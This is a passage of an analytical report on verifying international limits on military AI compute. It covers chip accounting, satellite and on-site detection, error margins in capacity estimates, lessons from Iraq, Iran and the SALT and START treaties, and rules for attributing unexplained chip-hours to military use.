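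Sales records identify buyers, but the chips may have moved since the sale. Customs data can help track chips across borders. These data omit domestic sales and are least reliable for smuggled chips, because smugglers avoid customs or make false declarations. Procurement notices sometimes name both the buyer and the number of chips, but they include only the purchases that a government chooses to publish, and an order may be late or canceled. Customs data and procurement notices are better for finding leads than for calculating a total.

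### Counting on site

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors inside a data center read the chips' identifiers and compare them with the declared inventory. This approach follows nuclear arms control, where inspectors have counted the warheads on deployed missiles during a limited number of tightly structured visits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical system of chip accounting around such visits. Every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier, and states would regularly report each chip's location and specifications to an international organization. Chips would be allowed only in data centers or at sites for production, storage or destruction, except for limited periods in transit.

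An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of reading every identifier. If 1% of the chips in a hall are missing from the declared list, checking 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one undeclared chip. This works only if the inspector can pick any chip in the building and nobody can fake the identifiers.

Counting chips on site also establishes their type, and uncertainty about type is the largest source of error in the satellite method. But inspectors count only the chips in the rooms they enter, so Baker and colleagues also want data centers checked for hidden rooms.

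### Searching for undeclared sites

Epoch AI finds most of the data centers it tracks through news, company announcements, social media and commercial databases, and then looks for them in satellite images. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, Epoch also found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site in the same business park. In Mississippi, it knew only the county and recognized Amazon's buildings because they resembled ones in Indiana.

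In each of these cases the team had an approximate location. FAS doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers in images without one, because the buildings can look too generic.

How easily satellites can detect a facility depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A facility of that size fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with an array of them stands out. The cooling for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits into a 12-meter container.

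The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin because it comes from a single image classifier, which found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which had 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is hiding the site. If somebody is, they think even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

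More efficient chips will also make a threshold in megawatts less useful. Ten megawatts of IT power supports about 5,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of Omaha's first building, 14,000 at the third building's ratio, and about 51,000, or half of the example cluster, at the ratio projected for the fifth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips instead of data centers partly for this reason. It also says that roughly 500 existing data centers have more than 10 megawatts, so a violator could spread a cluster over several ordinary sites without building anything.

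Electricity use might reveal a data center that looks like an ordinary building from above, because data centers use about the same amount of power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. An operator can also stay out of the utility's records by generating its own power. For the very largest sites, the draft superintelligence treaty relies on transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images, and considers it unlikely that any large data center currently runs on buried ones.

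Underground and disguised sites are harder to find, and thermal images may miss some of them. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge both likelier hiding places than the seabed. Seismic sensors can detect vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but only from nearby, so they are useful for confirming a suspected site, not for searching a whole country. This is one reason Baker and colleagues combine satellite images and open sources with inspections of suspect sites.

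National estimates from public sources have all of these gaps and others. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched 193 countries and listed 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. Most projects had no public figures for chips or computing power, so the researchers used investment value as a proxy. They couldn't identify an operator for 53% of the projects. They also warn that some states deliberately under-report sensitive projects such as supercomputers, and that coverage of China is especially poor. Military clusters are more likely than commercial ones to be missing from such a list, so it can't be used to estimate the military share.

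### Comparing chip supply with known sites

The amount of computing capacity at unknown locations is the total that manufacturers have delivered minus the capacity at known sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In November 2025, the 13 American sites that Epoch AI was tracking contained about 2.5 million. Epoch AI now tracks 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and in December 2026 it estimated that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval 30–79%).

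That interval is wide. At 46% coverage, unlocated computing is about 1.2 times as large as located computing. At 79% it is about a quarter as large, and at 30% it is 2.3 times as large.

Most of this remainder probably has an innocent explanation. Epoch AI's database leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and many sites below 100 megawatts. Some chips are in warehouses or have already worn out. A hidden military cluster would also be in this remainder, and nothing would distinguish it from the rest.

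The two totals also aren't independent. Epoch AI often infers the chips at a site from its estimates of chip ownership, which depend on its sales estimates. If the sales estimates list the wrong generation of chips for a company, both totals will be wrong, and comparing them may not reveal the error.

Tracing chips to owners narrows the gap further. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips can be traced to a specific company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in the category for China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, and treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could exceed this limit, because a chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known.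 For example, a company could buy 50,000 chips openly and install them in an undeclared building.

### What the error does to the excess

The example cluster had an estimated 100,000 H100-equivalents, and its operator declared 613.2 million chip-hours of civilian and military use. Suppose that the declared hours are correct, and that only the estimate of the cluster's size is wrong:

| True size (H100-equivalents) | How this could arise | Capacity (million chip-hours) | Excess (million chip-hours) | Compared with the original excess |
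|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Estimate too high by a factor of 2 | 438 | None | – |
| 71,400 | Too high by a factor of 1.4 | 625 | 12 | 0.05 times |
| 84,700 | Estimate is 118% of the true value | 742 | 129 | 0.5 times |
| 100,000 | Estimate correct | 876 | 263 | 1 |
| 129,900 | Estimate is 77% of the true value | 1,138 | 525 | 2 times |
| 140,000 | Too low by a factor of 1.4 | 1,226 | 613 | 2.3 times |
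| 200,000 | Too low by a factor of 2 | 1,752 | 1,139 | 4.3 times |

An error of a factor of two in the size estimate could thus change the calculated excess to anything from zero to more than four times the original figure. In the first row, the declared use exceeds what the cluster could deliver by 175 million chip-hours. An inspector who saw such a result would know that either the size estimate was too low or the operator had inflated its declared use, but not which.

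We can turn this around and ask how large an excess has to be before an error in capacity can't explain it. If the true capacity might be smaller than the estimate by a factor f, some excess certainly remains only when

excess as a share of estimated capacity > 1 − 1/f.

If a capacity estimate could be too high by a factor of 2, the estimated excess has to be more than 50% of estimated capacity to show that any excess exists. The threshold is 29% for a factor of 1.4, 9% for 1.1, and 1% for 1.01. The 30% excess in the example is barely above the threshold for 1.4, and Epoch AI expects one in five IT power estimates to be off by more than that factor. If half of those errors are overestimates, there is nearly a 10% chance that the example cluster has no excess, even if everyone knows which chips it contains.

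Measuring the excess requires more precision than showing that it exists. The percentage error in the excess equals the percentage error in capacity divided by the excess's share of capacity. An inspector therefore has to know capacity to within 3% to measure a 30% excess to within a tenth of its size, and to within 1% for a 10% excess. No remote method reliably comes close to this precision, but a count of serial numbers could. Errors in the declared hours add further uncertainty, and counting chips can't detect them.

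An operator that understood these margins would understate its chip count instead of leaving 30% of its hours unexplained. It could declare 72,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000 and account for nearly all of the declared chips' hours. The missing 28,000 would provide 245 million chip-hours a year, almost as much as the original excess, and a satellite estimate of 100,000 would still be within a factor of 1.4 of the declared figure. An inspector in the hall could detect the understatement much more easily. If the chips were all H100s and 28% of them weren't on the declared list, reading the serial numbers of ten random chips would have a 96% chance of exposing the false declaration.

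## Whether capacity beyond declared need shows military use

Suppose inspectors have read the serial numbers in the example cluster and confirmed that it has 100,000 H100-equivalents. Errors in the capacity estimate no longer matter, and the operator's account really does leave out 262.8 million chip-hours. A neighboring government might conclude that the army used them. Its reasoning would go like this:

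1. Someone can estimate how much computing the operator's civilian work needs.
2. The cluster's capacity is well above that need.
3. No civilian reason explains the difference.
4. So the difference probably serves a military purpose.

Counting the chips establishes only the cluster's size. Judging whether that is "well above" civilian need also requires a figure for the need, and the only one in the example is the operator's own declaration of 525.6 million chip-hours. The claim that no civilian reason explains the difference is usually the weakest, because there are many possible civilian reasons. Even if all of them are ruled out, whether "probably" is justified in the conclusion depends on how common hidden military work is.

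### Innocent reasons for spare capacity

Operators buy enough chips to meet peak demand. If demand for a chatbot varies smoothly between 40% and 100% of its peak over a day, it averages 70%, so an operator with just enough chips for the peak leaves 30% of its chip-hours idle. That would explain all the excess in the example. Some operators fill the quiet hours with training or low-priority jobs, so they should have less idle capacity. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average. This is only a rough guide to chip use, because idle chips still draw some power and busy ones often draw less than their maximum. By that standard, a cluster whose declared uses fill 70% of its chip-hours looks ordinary.

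Some chips are also broken or held in reserve. In a large training run, one failed chip can hold up all the others, so operators keep spares ready to take over. If spares and chips awaiting repair made up 5% of the example cluster, they would account for 43.8 million chip-hours, a sixth of the excess. The 5% is an assumption, but a real operator could support its own figure with repair logs. Uninstalled spare parts in a warehouse would appear in sales records but provide no chip-hours.

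Data centers grow in large steps, too. The third building at Google's Omaha site more than doubled Epoch AI's estimate of capacity there, and customers may take months to fill a building like that. Suppose demand grows by a factor g over a year, and the operator builds at the start of the year for the demand it expects at the end. The average share of capacity in use is then

(1 − 1/g) ÷ ln g.

If demand doubles over the year, 28% of the year's chip-hours are idle. If it grows 2.6-fold, as 8-bit capacity recently did in a year, 36% are idle. An inspector can test whether expected growth explains the excess by waiting, since the excess should then shrink as customers arrive.

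Investors who misjudge demand can leave any share of a data center's capacity unused for years, even all of it. But unused capacity loses money, so an honest owner should be advertising the space, cutting prices or selling the chips. Misjudged demand doesn't explain why an owner would pay to keep 30,000 chips idle while turning customers away.

Commercial secrecy differs from the other explanations because the chips are in use, but the operator won't say what for. The excess in the example is enough for a major training run, which a developer might well want to hide from competitors. Outsiders will find this explanation the hardest to check, because a secret commercial training run draws the same power as a secret military one.

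Any of these except the spares could account for most or all of a 30% excess. They would not easily account for a cluster a hundred times larger than its declared work requires, unless the cluster had just opened or had failed commercially. Two disarmament treaties rely on a similar idea, that a large enough quantity is hard to justify for any peaceful purpose.

### Quantity as a legal test

Anthrax bacteria are useful for testing vaccines, and many poisonous chemicals have industrial uses, so neither treaty could simply ban them. Both treaties instead define what is banned partly by amount.

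Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, reprinted by the National Academies, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...". The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the ban on agents is therefore not absolute. The article's second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, in any quantity.

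Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on both its intended use and its quantity. Article II defines toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A state that stockpiles a nerve agent precursor therefore can't rely on its stated intention alone. If it has far more than its declared industry could use, the stock is legally a chemical weapon, even if nobody has put any of it into a shell.

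Neither clause defines how much is too much, or separates civilian from military purposes as a cap on military compute would. The chemical convention permits protective work against chemical weapons and any military purpose that doesn't use toxicity as a method of warfare. An army may keep a poisonous chemical as rocket fuel, for example. Showing that a quantity exceeds civilian need would therefore not be enough to show a breach of the convention, because a permitted military need might explain the rest.

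These clauses are also hard to apply to computing because they cover substances that exist, whereas unused chip-hours are more like a factory's idle capacity. The chemical convention defines production capacity separately, as the most a plant could produce in a year under conditions optimized for quantity. If a plant could make 300 tonnes of pesticide a year but makes 100, the clause on quantities doesn't apply to the 200 tonnes it doesn't make. Capacity alone can make a plant a "chemical weapons production facility", but mainly where its product is on the convention's most restrictive list, or could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. AI chips are far from meeting such a condition because they have extensive civilian uses.

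### Iraq's growth medium

Inferring military use from excess quantities had its best-known success in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq told UNSCOM that ten people had done some basic military research on bacteria and had never made a weapon.

In April 1995 UNSCOM presented evidence against Iraq's account in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). A state purchasing body had imported nearly 39,000 kg of complex growth medium, a nutrient mix for growing bacteria, in 1988 alone. Iraq said the medium was for diagnostic tests in hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg of all such media a year, so the imports would have lasted about 195 years. The manufacturer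 guaranteed the medium for only four to five years, and the hospitals would have used at most one tonne in that time.

UNSCOM's figure for civilian need was rough. UNSCOM described Iraq's declarations of hospital use as imprecise and changing. The uncertainty hardly mattered, because even if the hospitals had needed ten times that figure, they would have used only 10 of the 39 tonnes before the guarantee ran out.

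Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left some 17 tonnes unaccounted for. (The Trench's figures in *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* are 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing, because they cover all imports before 1991.) Iraq offered innocent explanations, and UNSCOM tested them:

| Iraq's explanation | What UNSCOM found |
|---|---|
| The medium was for hospital diagnosis | It came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although hospitals normally get packages of 0.1 to 1 kg because opened medium spoils quickly. The types hospitals used most were missing. |
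| The size of the order was a one-time mistake | Iraq bought more in large packages in 1989 and 1990, while its health ministry went on buying small amounts for hospitals. |
| Hospitals received the missing 17 tonnes, and rioters destroyed it in 1991 | By Iraq's account, only hospitals in regions with riots had received any. Iraq never resupplied them, although it had plenty left. |
| Documents proved the deliveries | Iraq admitted that it had "recreated" them. |

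Even then, UNSCOM concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these and other materials, and used part of them, to make agents for biological weapons.

The next United Nations *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), from October, describes how Iraq made its admissions in stages. On July 1 Iraq acknowledged an offensive program that had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons, and it repeated the denial on August 4. Three days later Hussein Kamel Hassan, the general who had run the weapons programs, left for Jordan, and on August 17 Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. It declared at least 19,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 liters of concentrated anthrax and 2,200 liters of concentrated aflatoxin, a poison from mold.

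It is debatable how much the growth medium contributed to Iraq's admissions. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, a chapter of a 2004 US Senate report, quotes a 2002 American intelligence estimate as saying that Iraq admitted the program only after UNSCOM had confronted it with "irrefutable evidence" of excessive purchases. But Iraq had also told UNSCOM that it would address the biological question in late June if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good, and it admitted the filled weapons only after the general's departure. The medium probably made Iraq's original story impossible to defend, but it couldn't show what Iraq had put into bombs.

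The excess was also a poor measure of how much agent Iraq had made, because more than half of the medium was still in its drums. In July 1995 UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new figures for agent production and medium consumption to account for the missing 17 tonnes. Once a state knows the size of the gap inspectors have found, it can write a declaration that explains it. An operator that learned of the missing 262.8 million chip-hours could do the same by inventing a few research projects.

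Years later, the same accounting contributed to a serious error. The 2002 estimate cited the unresolved accounts for Iraq's stored biological material, but the American-led forces that invaded in 2003 found no biological weapons stockpile. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country afterwards, and its *ISG Final Report* found no direct evidence that Iraq had used a growth medium the group examined to make anthrax after 1991. One reason for the error was that Iraq had secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons and materials, as UNSCOM told the United Nations in 1999, so nobody could check what was gone. The gap in Iraq's accounts was good evidence of a past program but much weaker evidence of a remaining stockpile.

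### Iran's enriched uranium

In Iraq, inspectors had to work out where the material had gone. But until June 2025 they knew roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had and where it was, and the argument was about its purpose.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to 3.67%, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The agency based this estimate on information from Iran, inspections up to the previous day and the plants' past operation. According to the IAEA, no other Non-Proliferation Treaty member without nuclear weapons has produced such material.

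Britain, France and Germany openly drew this inference about Iran. In their statement in the UK Government's *IAEA Board of Governors on the JCPoA, September 2025* (2025), they put Iran's stockpile at more than ten "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material for which the IAEA can't rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. They saw no credible civilian justification for this level of enrichment and said it raised serious concerns about Iran's "true intent". The European Union made a similar point about the amount of highly enriched uranium in the EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*. Iran has long denied that it wants a bomb.

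The IAEA was more careful. Before the strikes, its head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that he couldn't provide assurance that Iran's program was exclusively peaceful (UN News, 2025). He later said that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this didn't mean Iran had a bomb, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

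Grossi's caution matters because capacity with no civilian purpose isn't necessarily in military use. A government may build up a capability without having decided to use it, perhaps to gain leverage in negotiations or to shorten the time it would need later. It could likewise pay a company to keep 30,000 AI chips idle in case of war. None of the past year's chip-hours would be military, but neighboring countries would have good reason to fear breakout, meaning a switch from permitted to prohibited use faster than they could respond.

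The European argument is also stronger than any argument based on excess chips could be, because it relies on the type of material as well as the amount. The 60% uranium was less than 5% of Iran's total enriched stockpile by weight, but its enrichment level was hard to reconcile with any civilian need. AI chips have no obvious equivalent of enrichment level, because civilian and military work use the same chips.

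Even the quantity has become uncertain since the war. The IAEA can't rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, according to the agency's report of November 13, 2026, as described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but hasn't let inspectors enter.

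### How far an excess should change the odds

Some invented numbers show how much an excess can add to a suspicion. Suppose that 5% of clusters hide military work, and that a large excess appears in 80% of those and in 20% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 clusters:

- 50 hide military work, and 40 of them show a large excess.
- 950 are honest, and 190 of them show a large excess.

Of the 230 clusters with a large excess, 40 (about 17%) are used for hidden military work. That is more than three times the 5% rate among all 1,000 clusters, but a government that accused all 230 operators would be wrong about 190 of them. Of the 770 clusters without a large excess, 10 (1.3%) are used for hidden military work.

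The result depends heavily on how often honest operators have a large excess:

| Honest clusters with a large excess | Chance that a cluster with a large excess hides military work |
|---|---|
| 2% | 68% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 60% | 7% |

Iraq's growth medium belongs near the top of this table because few health ministries would buy 195 years' worth of supplies for civilian use alone. A 30% excess in an AI cluster probably belongs near the bottom, since daily peaks in demand or a new building can easily produce one.

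The starting figure matters just as much. If 20% of clusters hid military work instead of 5%, a large excess would raise the chance to 50%. Nobody knows the real share for AI clusters, and it surely differs between countries and operators. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized nuclear weapons program until 2003, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. If they are right, suspicion of Iran was already substantial before anyone measured its uranium.

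The 80% could also change, because violators can learn what inspectors look for. An operator that labels its military hours as civilian shows no excess. If enough violators did this that only 20% of them showed a large excess, the same share as honest operators, finding one would leave the chance of a violation at 5%.

### Evidence that would strengthen the inference

Further evidence helps if it is much more common among violators than among honest operators. If the starting odds of a violation are 1 to 19, and a large excess is four times as common among violators (80%) as among honest operators (20%), then finding one raises the odds to 4 to 19.

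Suppose the operator says the chips were idle, but the electricity meter shows them running at full power. If this happens in 90% of the suspicious clusters that hide military work and 30% of the innocent ones, it triples the odds of military work and raises the probability to 39%. The probability isn't higher because some innocent operators are hiding a commercial job. Suppose the operator then can't name a paying customer, even in confidence. If this is true of 60% of the remaining violators and 5% of the remaining innocent operators, it multiplies the odds by another 12 and raises the probability to 88%.

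These percentages are also invented, but they show why evidence about the customer is more useful than evidence about power use. Meter readings can rule out idleness, daily peaks and empty buildings as explanations for the excess capacity, but not commercial secrecy. Contracts, payments and interviews with the engineers could rule that out too.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence don't share an innocent explanation. A careless purchasing clerk could have ordered both too much medium and the wrong size of drum, so the drums added less to the case against Iraq than they seem to. The repeat orders were stronger evidence because one mistake couldn't explain them.

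By 1995 UNSCOM had much evidence besides the growth medium, including information from former suppliers about equipment (United Nations, 2003). Iraq had bought a spray dryer that could produce particles of 1 to 10 micrometers, a size suited to spreading biological agents but not to the pesticide Iraq said the dryer was for. Its plant at Al Hakam, supposedly for animal feed, had costly air filters of the kind used with infectious material, and Iraq had falsified the end-user certificate for a fermenter there.

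Similar evidence could reveal an AI cluster's military use. An operator might claim that its unexplained chips serve chatbot customers when they are wired together for a single large training run and disconnected from the internet. Its suppliers might remember seeing military officers at the site. Forged job records would be especially strong evidence, although a company with no military work might also forge records to hide smuggled chips or evade taxes.

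### Why civilian need is harder to fix for AI

Hospitals run a limited number of diagnostic tests, and each uses a small amount of growth medium. A hospital given ten times as much medium would not have more patients to test. An AI developer, however, can often find uses for extra computing. It can run more experiments, train a larger model, or let existing models work longer on each question. All of this may be useful civilian work, so there is no obvious point at which the developer has enough.

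Civilian need also changes faster than inspectors could measure it. At a fast-growing company, an inspector who based this year's estimate on last year's use could be wrong by a factor of two or more. More efficient software, meanwhile, reduces the computing needed for the same service. The operator has some control over its civilian need, and could inflate it by answering simple questions with an unnecessarily large model. Those computing hours would be civilian, but the operator could later switch to a smaller model and free the chips for military use.

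Unused chip-hours are recorded only in logs and meter readings, so an inspector who arrives in December can't tell from the chips whether they were idle in March. Unused growth medium, by contrast, stays in its drums, where inspectors can weigh it, as they did with the 22 tonnes in Iraq.

This matters more for AI compute than it did for UNSCOM because the likely excess is much smaller. UNSCOM could have underestimated hospital need tenfold and still had a strong case. In the example cluster, if the true civilian need is just 50% above the declared 525.6 million chip-hours, it is 788.4 million. Adding the 87.6 million declared military chip-hours gives 876 million, which equals the cluster's capacity and leaves no excess.

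## Rules for assigning the excess

A cap on military compute needs an attribution rule, which turns an incomplete account of a cluster into one figure for its military use. Suppose inspectors have now checked the example cluster's civilian work as well as its chips, and could confirm only 45 of the 60 percentage points that the operator declared as civilian. The year's 876 million chip-hours then fall into four parts:

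- V, civilian use that inspectors confirmed: 45%
- U, declared civilian use that they couldn't confirm: 15%
- D, declared military use: 10%
- E, the excess: 30%

States could calculate the military share, M, in at least eight ways:

| Rule | Formula | Military share | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | M = 100% if military owners hold at least half, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Declared military use | M = D | 10% | 87.6 |
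| Proportional | M = D + E × D ÷ (D + U + V) | 14.3% | 125.1 |
| Excess above a threshold T | M = D + (E − T), or just D if E is below T | 30% | 262.8 |
| Whole excess | M = D + E | 40% | 350.4 |
| Everything unconfirmed | M = D + E + U | 55% | 481.8 |
| Whole facility | M = 100% if D is above 0, otherwise 0 | 100% | 876 |
| Conversion speed | M = share of chips that could switch to military work within R days | 100% | 876 |

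These results apply when a civilian company owns the cluster, T is 10 points, and the operator could switch any of its chips within R days.

The operator complies with a 20% cap under three of these rules and exceeds it under the other five. If states agreed on the cap but not the rule, they could still disagree about whether this operator complied. They could offset a strict rule with a looser cap. This operator would have ten points to spare under either a 20% cap on declared military use or a 50% cap that counted the whole excess. But the 50% cap would also let an operator with no excess openly give half its cluster to the army. The choice of rule therefore affects which operators bear the burden and what they have a reason to hide.

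### What each rule encourages

Suppose that 20 of the 30 unexplained points were really military work and the other 10 were idle time, so the true military share was 30%. The operator could declare the 20 points honestly, leave them out, or falsely call them civilian. If inspectors still confirm only the same 45 points, the rules that depend on use give these military shares:

| Rule | Honest declaration | Omission | False civilian label |
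|---|---|---|---|
| Declared military use | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Proportional | 33% | 14% | 11% |
| Excess above 10 points | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Whole excess | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Everything unconfirmed | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Whole facility | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Counting only declared military use rewards operators for leaving military hours blank, which they can do without lying. Honest operators with military customers therefore use up allowance that less honest competitors keep.

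The proportional rule treats unexplained hours as a random sample of all hours. This makes sense for lost records or for spare chips kept available for every customer, but much less for hours the operator chose to leave out. An operator that declares no military use gets a military share of zero, however large its excess, while an honest operator with many military customers has most of its idle time counted as military.

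The main advantage of counting the whole excess as military is that operators gain nothing by leaving military work out of their declarations, because moving an hour from "military" to "unexplained" leaves the total unchanged. But the rule wrongly burdens anyone with idle chips, a half-empty new building or a secret commercial project. It also gives operators a strong reason to inflate their civilian declarations by inventing jobs or running pointless ones. Keeping 30,000 H100-equivalents busy for a year could take 220 to 330 gigawatt-hours for the computing equipment alone, at the power ratios of the Memphis and Indiana sites. Some operators might pay for that electricity to avoid a higher military count.

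A threshold keeps operators with ordinary idle time from being counted as partly military. In the example above, it gives the correct answer for an honest operator because the 10 points it ignores happen to equal the idle time. An operator with more idle time than the threshold allows would still look partly military. An operator with many clusters could leave 10 points unexplained at each, and with ten equal-sized clusters could hide as much computing as one entire cluster provides.

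States might instead exempt sites below 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the operator could then split its 100,000 into eleven sites of about 9,100 each and avoid being counted. The separate sites would be less useful for one large training run, but they could still run existing models for an army. Adding up all sites with the same owner or customer would close this loophole, provided that verifiers can identify the owners and customers.

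Of the four stricter rules based on use, only counting everything unconfirmed as military ensures that a false civilian label gains nothing unless it survives inspection. This rule rewards operators for opening their records, but it penalizes those with good reasons for secrecy, such as a company that processes patient data or trains a valuable model. All 15 unconfirmed points in the example might be such work. The rule also gives inspectors a lot of power, since a rival state could raise the count by working slowly or refusing to be convinced. An operator could respond by moving its easily checked civilian work into the monitored cluster and its military work to a place that inspectors don't visit.

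The whole-facility rule encourages operators to separate military from civilian work. If the operator moved its declared military work into a separate building with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the count would fall from 100,000 to 10,000. Verifiers could then monitor the military building. It would not help them if two companies each claimed half of the same networked hall on paper. Until the operator separates the work, the rule burdens its civilian customers by counting the chips they use. It also penalizes honest disclosure, because an operator that admits to 1% military use has its whole facility counted, while one that admits to none has nothing counted until someone proves otherwise.

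Under the owner rule, the example cluster has no military compute, although its operator admits to 10% military use. The rule would give armies a reason to rent compute instead of buying it, and investors with military ties could avoid the rule by reducing their stakes to just below half. It would also count a military-owned company's whole cluster as military, even if the company ran only chat assistants for the public.

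Conversion speed addresses breakout because it measures the chips an army could use soon, not the hours it used last year. A chip would count as military if it could be converted within R, the time other states need to respond. An operator can switch ordinary AI chips to military work by loading a different job, so nearly every commercial cluster would count in full. Operators could lower their count by adding technical barriers to conversion. For example, if the 45% of capacity confirmed as civilian ran on chips with locks that take 90 days to remove, and R were 30 days, the military share would fall to 55%. These locks are hypothetical, and an operator could cheat by secretly preparing to defeat them.

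### How nuclear treaties counted hidden warheads

During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and bombers, but not the warheads inside. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) limited launchers because nobody could verify the number of warheads without on-site inspections, which Moscow refused.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty in 1979. Neither ratified it, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation both honored it until 1986. The treaty's text (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1979) sets a stricter limit for launchers of missiles with several warheads that can hit separate targets, known as MIRVs. If either side had tested a type of launcher with MIRVs, all its launchers of that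 type except test and training launchers counted toward the stricter limit, regardless of what each one held.

During the negotiations, Soviet officials accepted this for three types of missile but wanted two missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, treated as a special case, the head of the US arms control agency told Henry Kissinger (Iklé, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*). Under the final treaty, every intercontinental missile launcher in the two areas counted, which is close to a whole-facility rule.

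Bombers raised a different difficulty because the Soviet Union used some airplanes of a heavy bomber type as tankers. SALT II let a state exclude such an airplane only if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it couldn't do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to check these differences by national technical means, such as satellites. A different coat of paint wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't affect what the airplane can do. The Soviet Union had six months after the treaty entered into force to add qualifying differences to 31 Myasishchev tankers. The two sides also agreed to exclude the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter, by name.

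The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but nobody counted 6,000 objects. A "warhead" in START was a unit of account, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. Each type of missile or bomber had an agreed number, and the total was

counted warheads = sum over all types of (deployed launchers or bombers × warheads attributed to that type).

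For most missiles, the number of warheads counted was the largest that the type had carried in tests. An empty silo still counted as holding a fully loaded missile. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) notes that the silo counted this way until its owner destroyed it by digging or blasting it out to a depth of several meters. Within limits, states could remove warheads from some missiles and claim a lower number.

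START's negotiators also expected that a state might test a new missile with very few warheads to get a low number. They therefore set a minimum, which they based on throw-weight, roughly the payload a missile can carry:

minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down.

For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kg and a lightest warhead of 100 kg, dividing 40% of the throw-weight by the warhead's weight gives 4.4, or 4 warheads after rounding. Modern missiles use about half their throw-weight for warheads, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40% because some of its designs were less efficient.

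The rules counted many bombers as far fewer warheads than they could carry. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, although it could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as 8, although it could carry up to 16. These reduced counts applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind. The US State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* counted any additional ones by the number of cruise missiles they were actually equipped to carry. A bomber with only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead.

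Later treaties handled missiles and bombers differently:

| Treaty | Missiles | Bombers |
|---|---|---|
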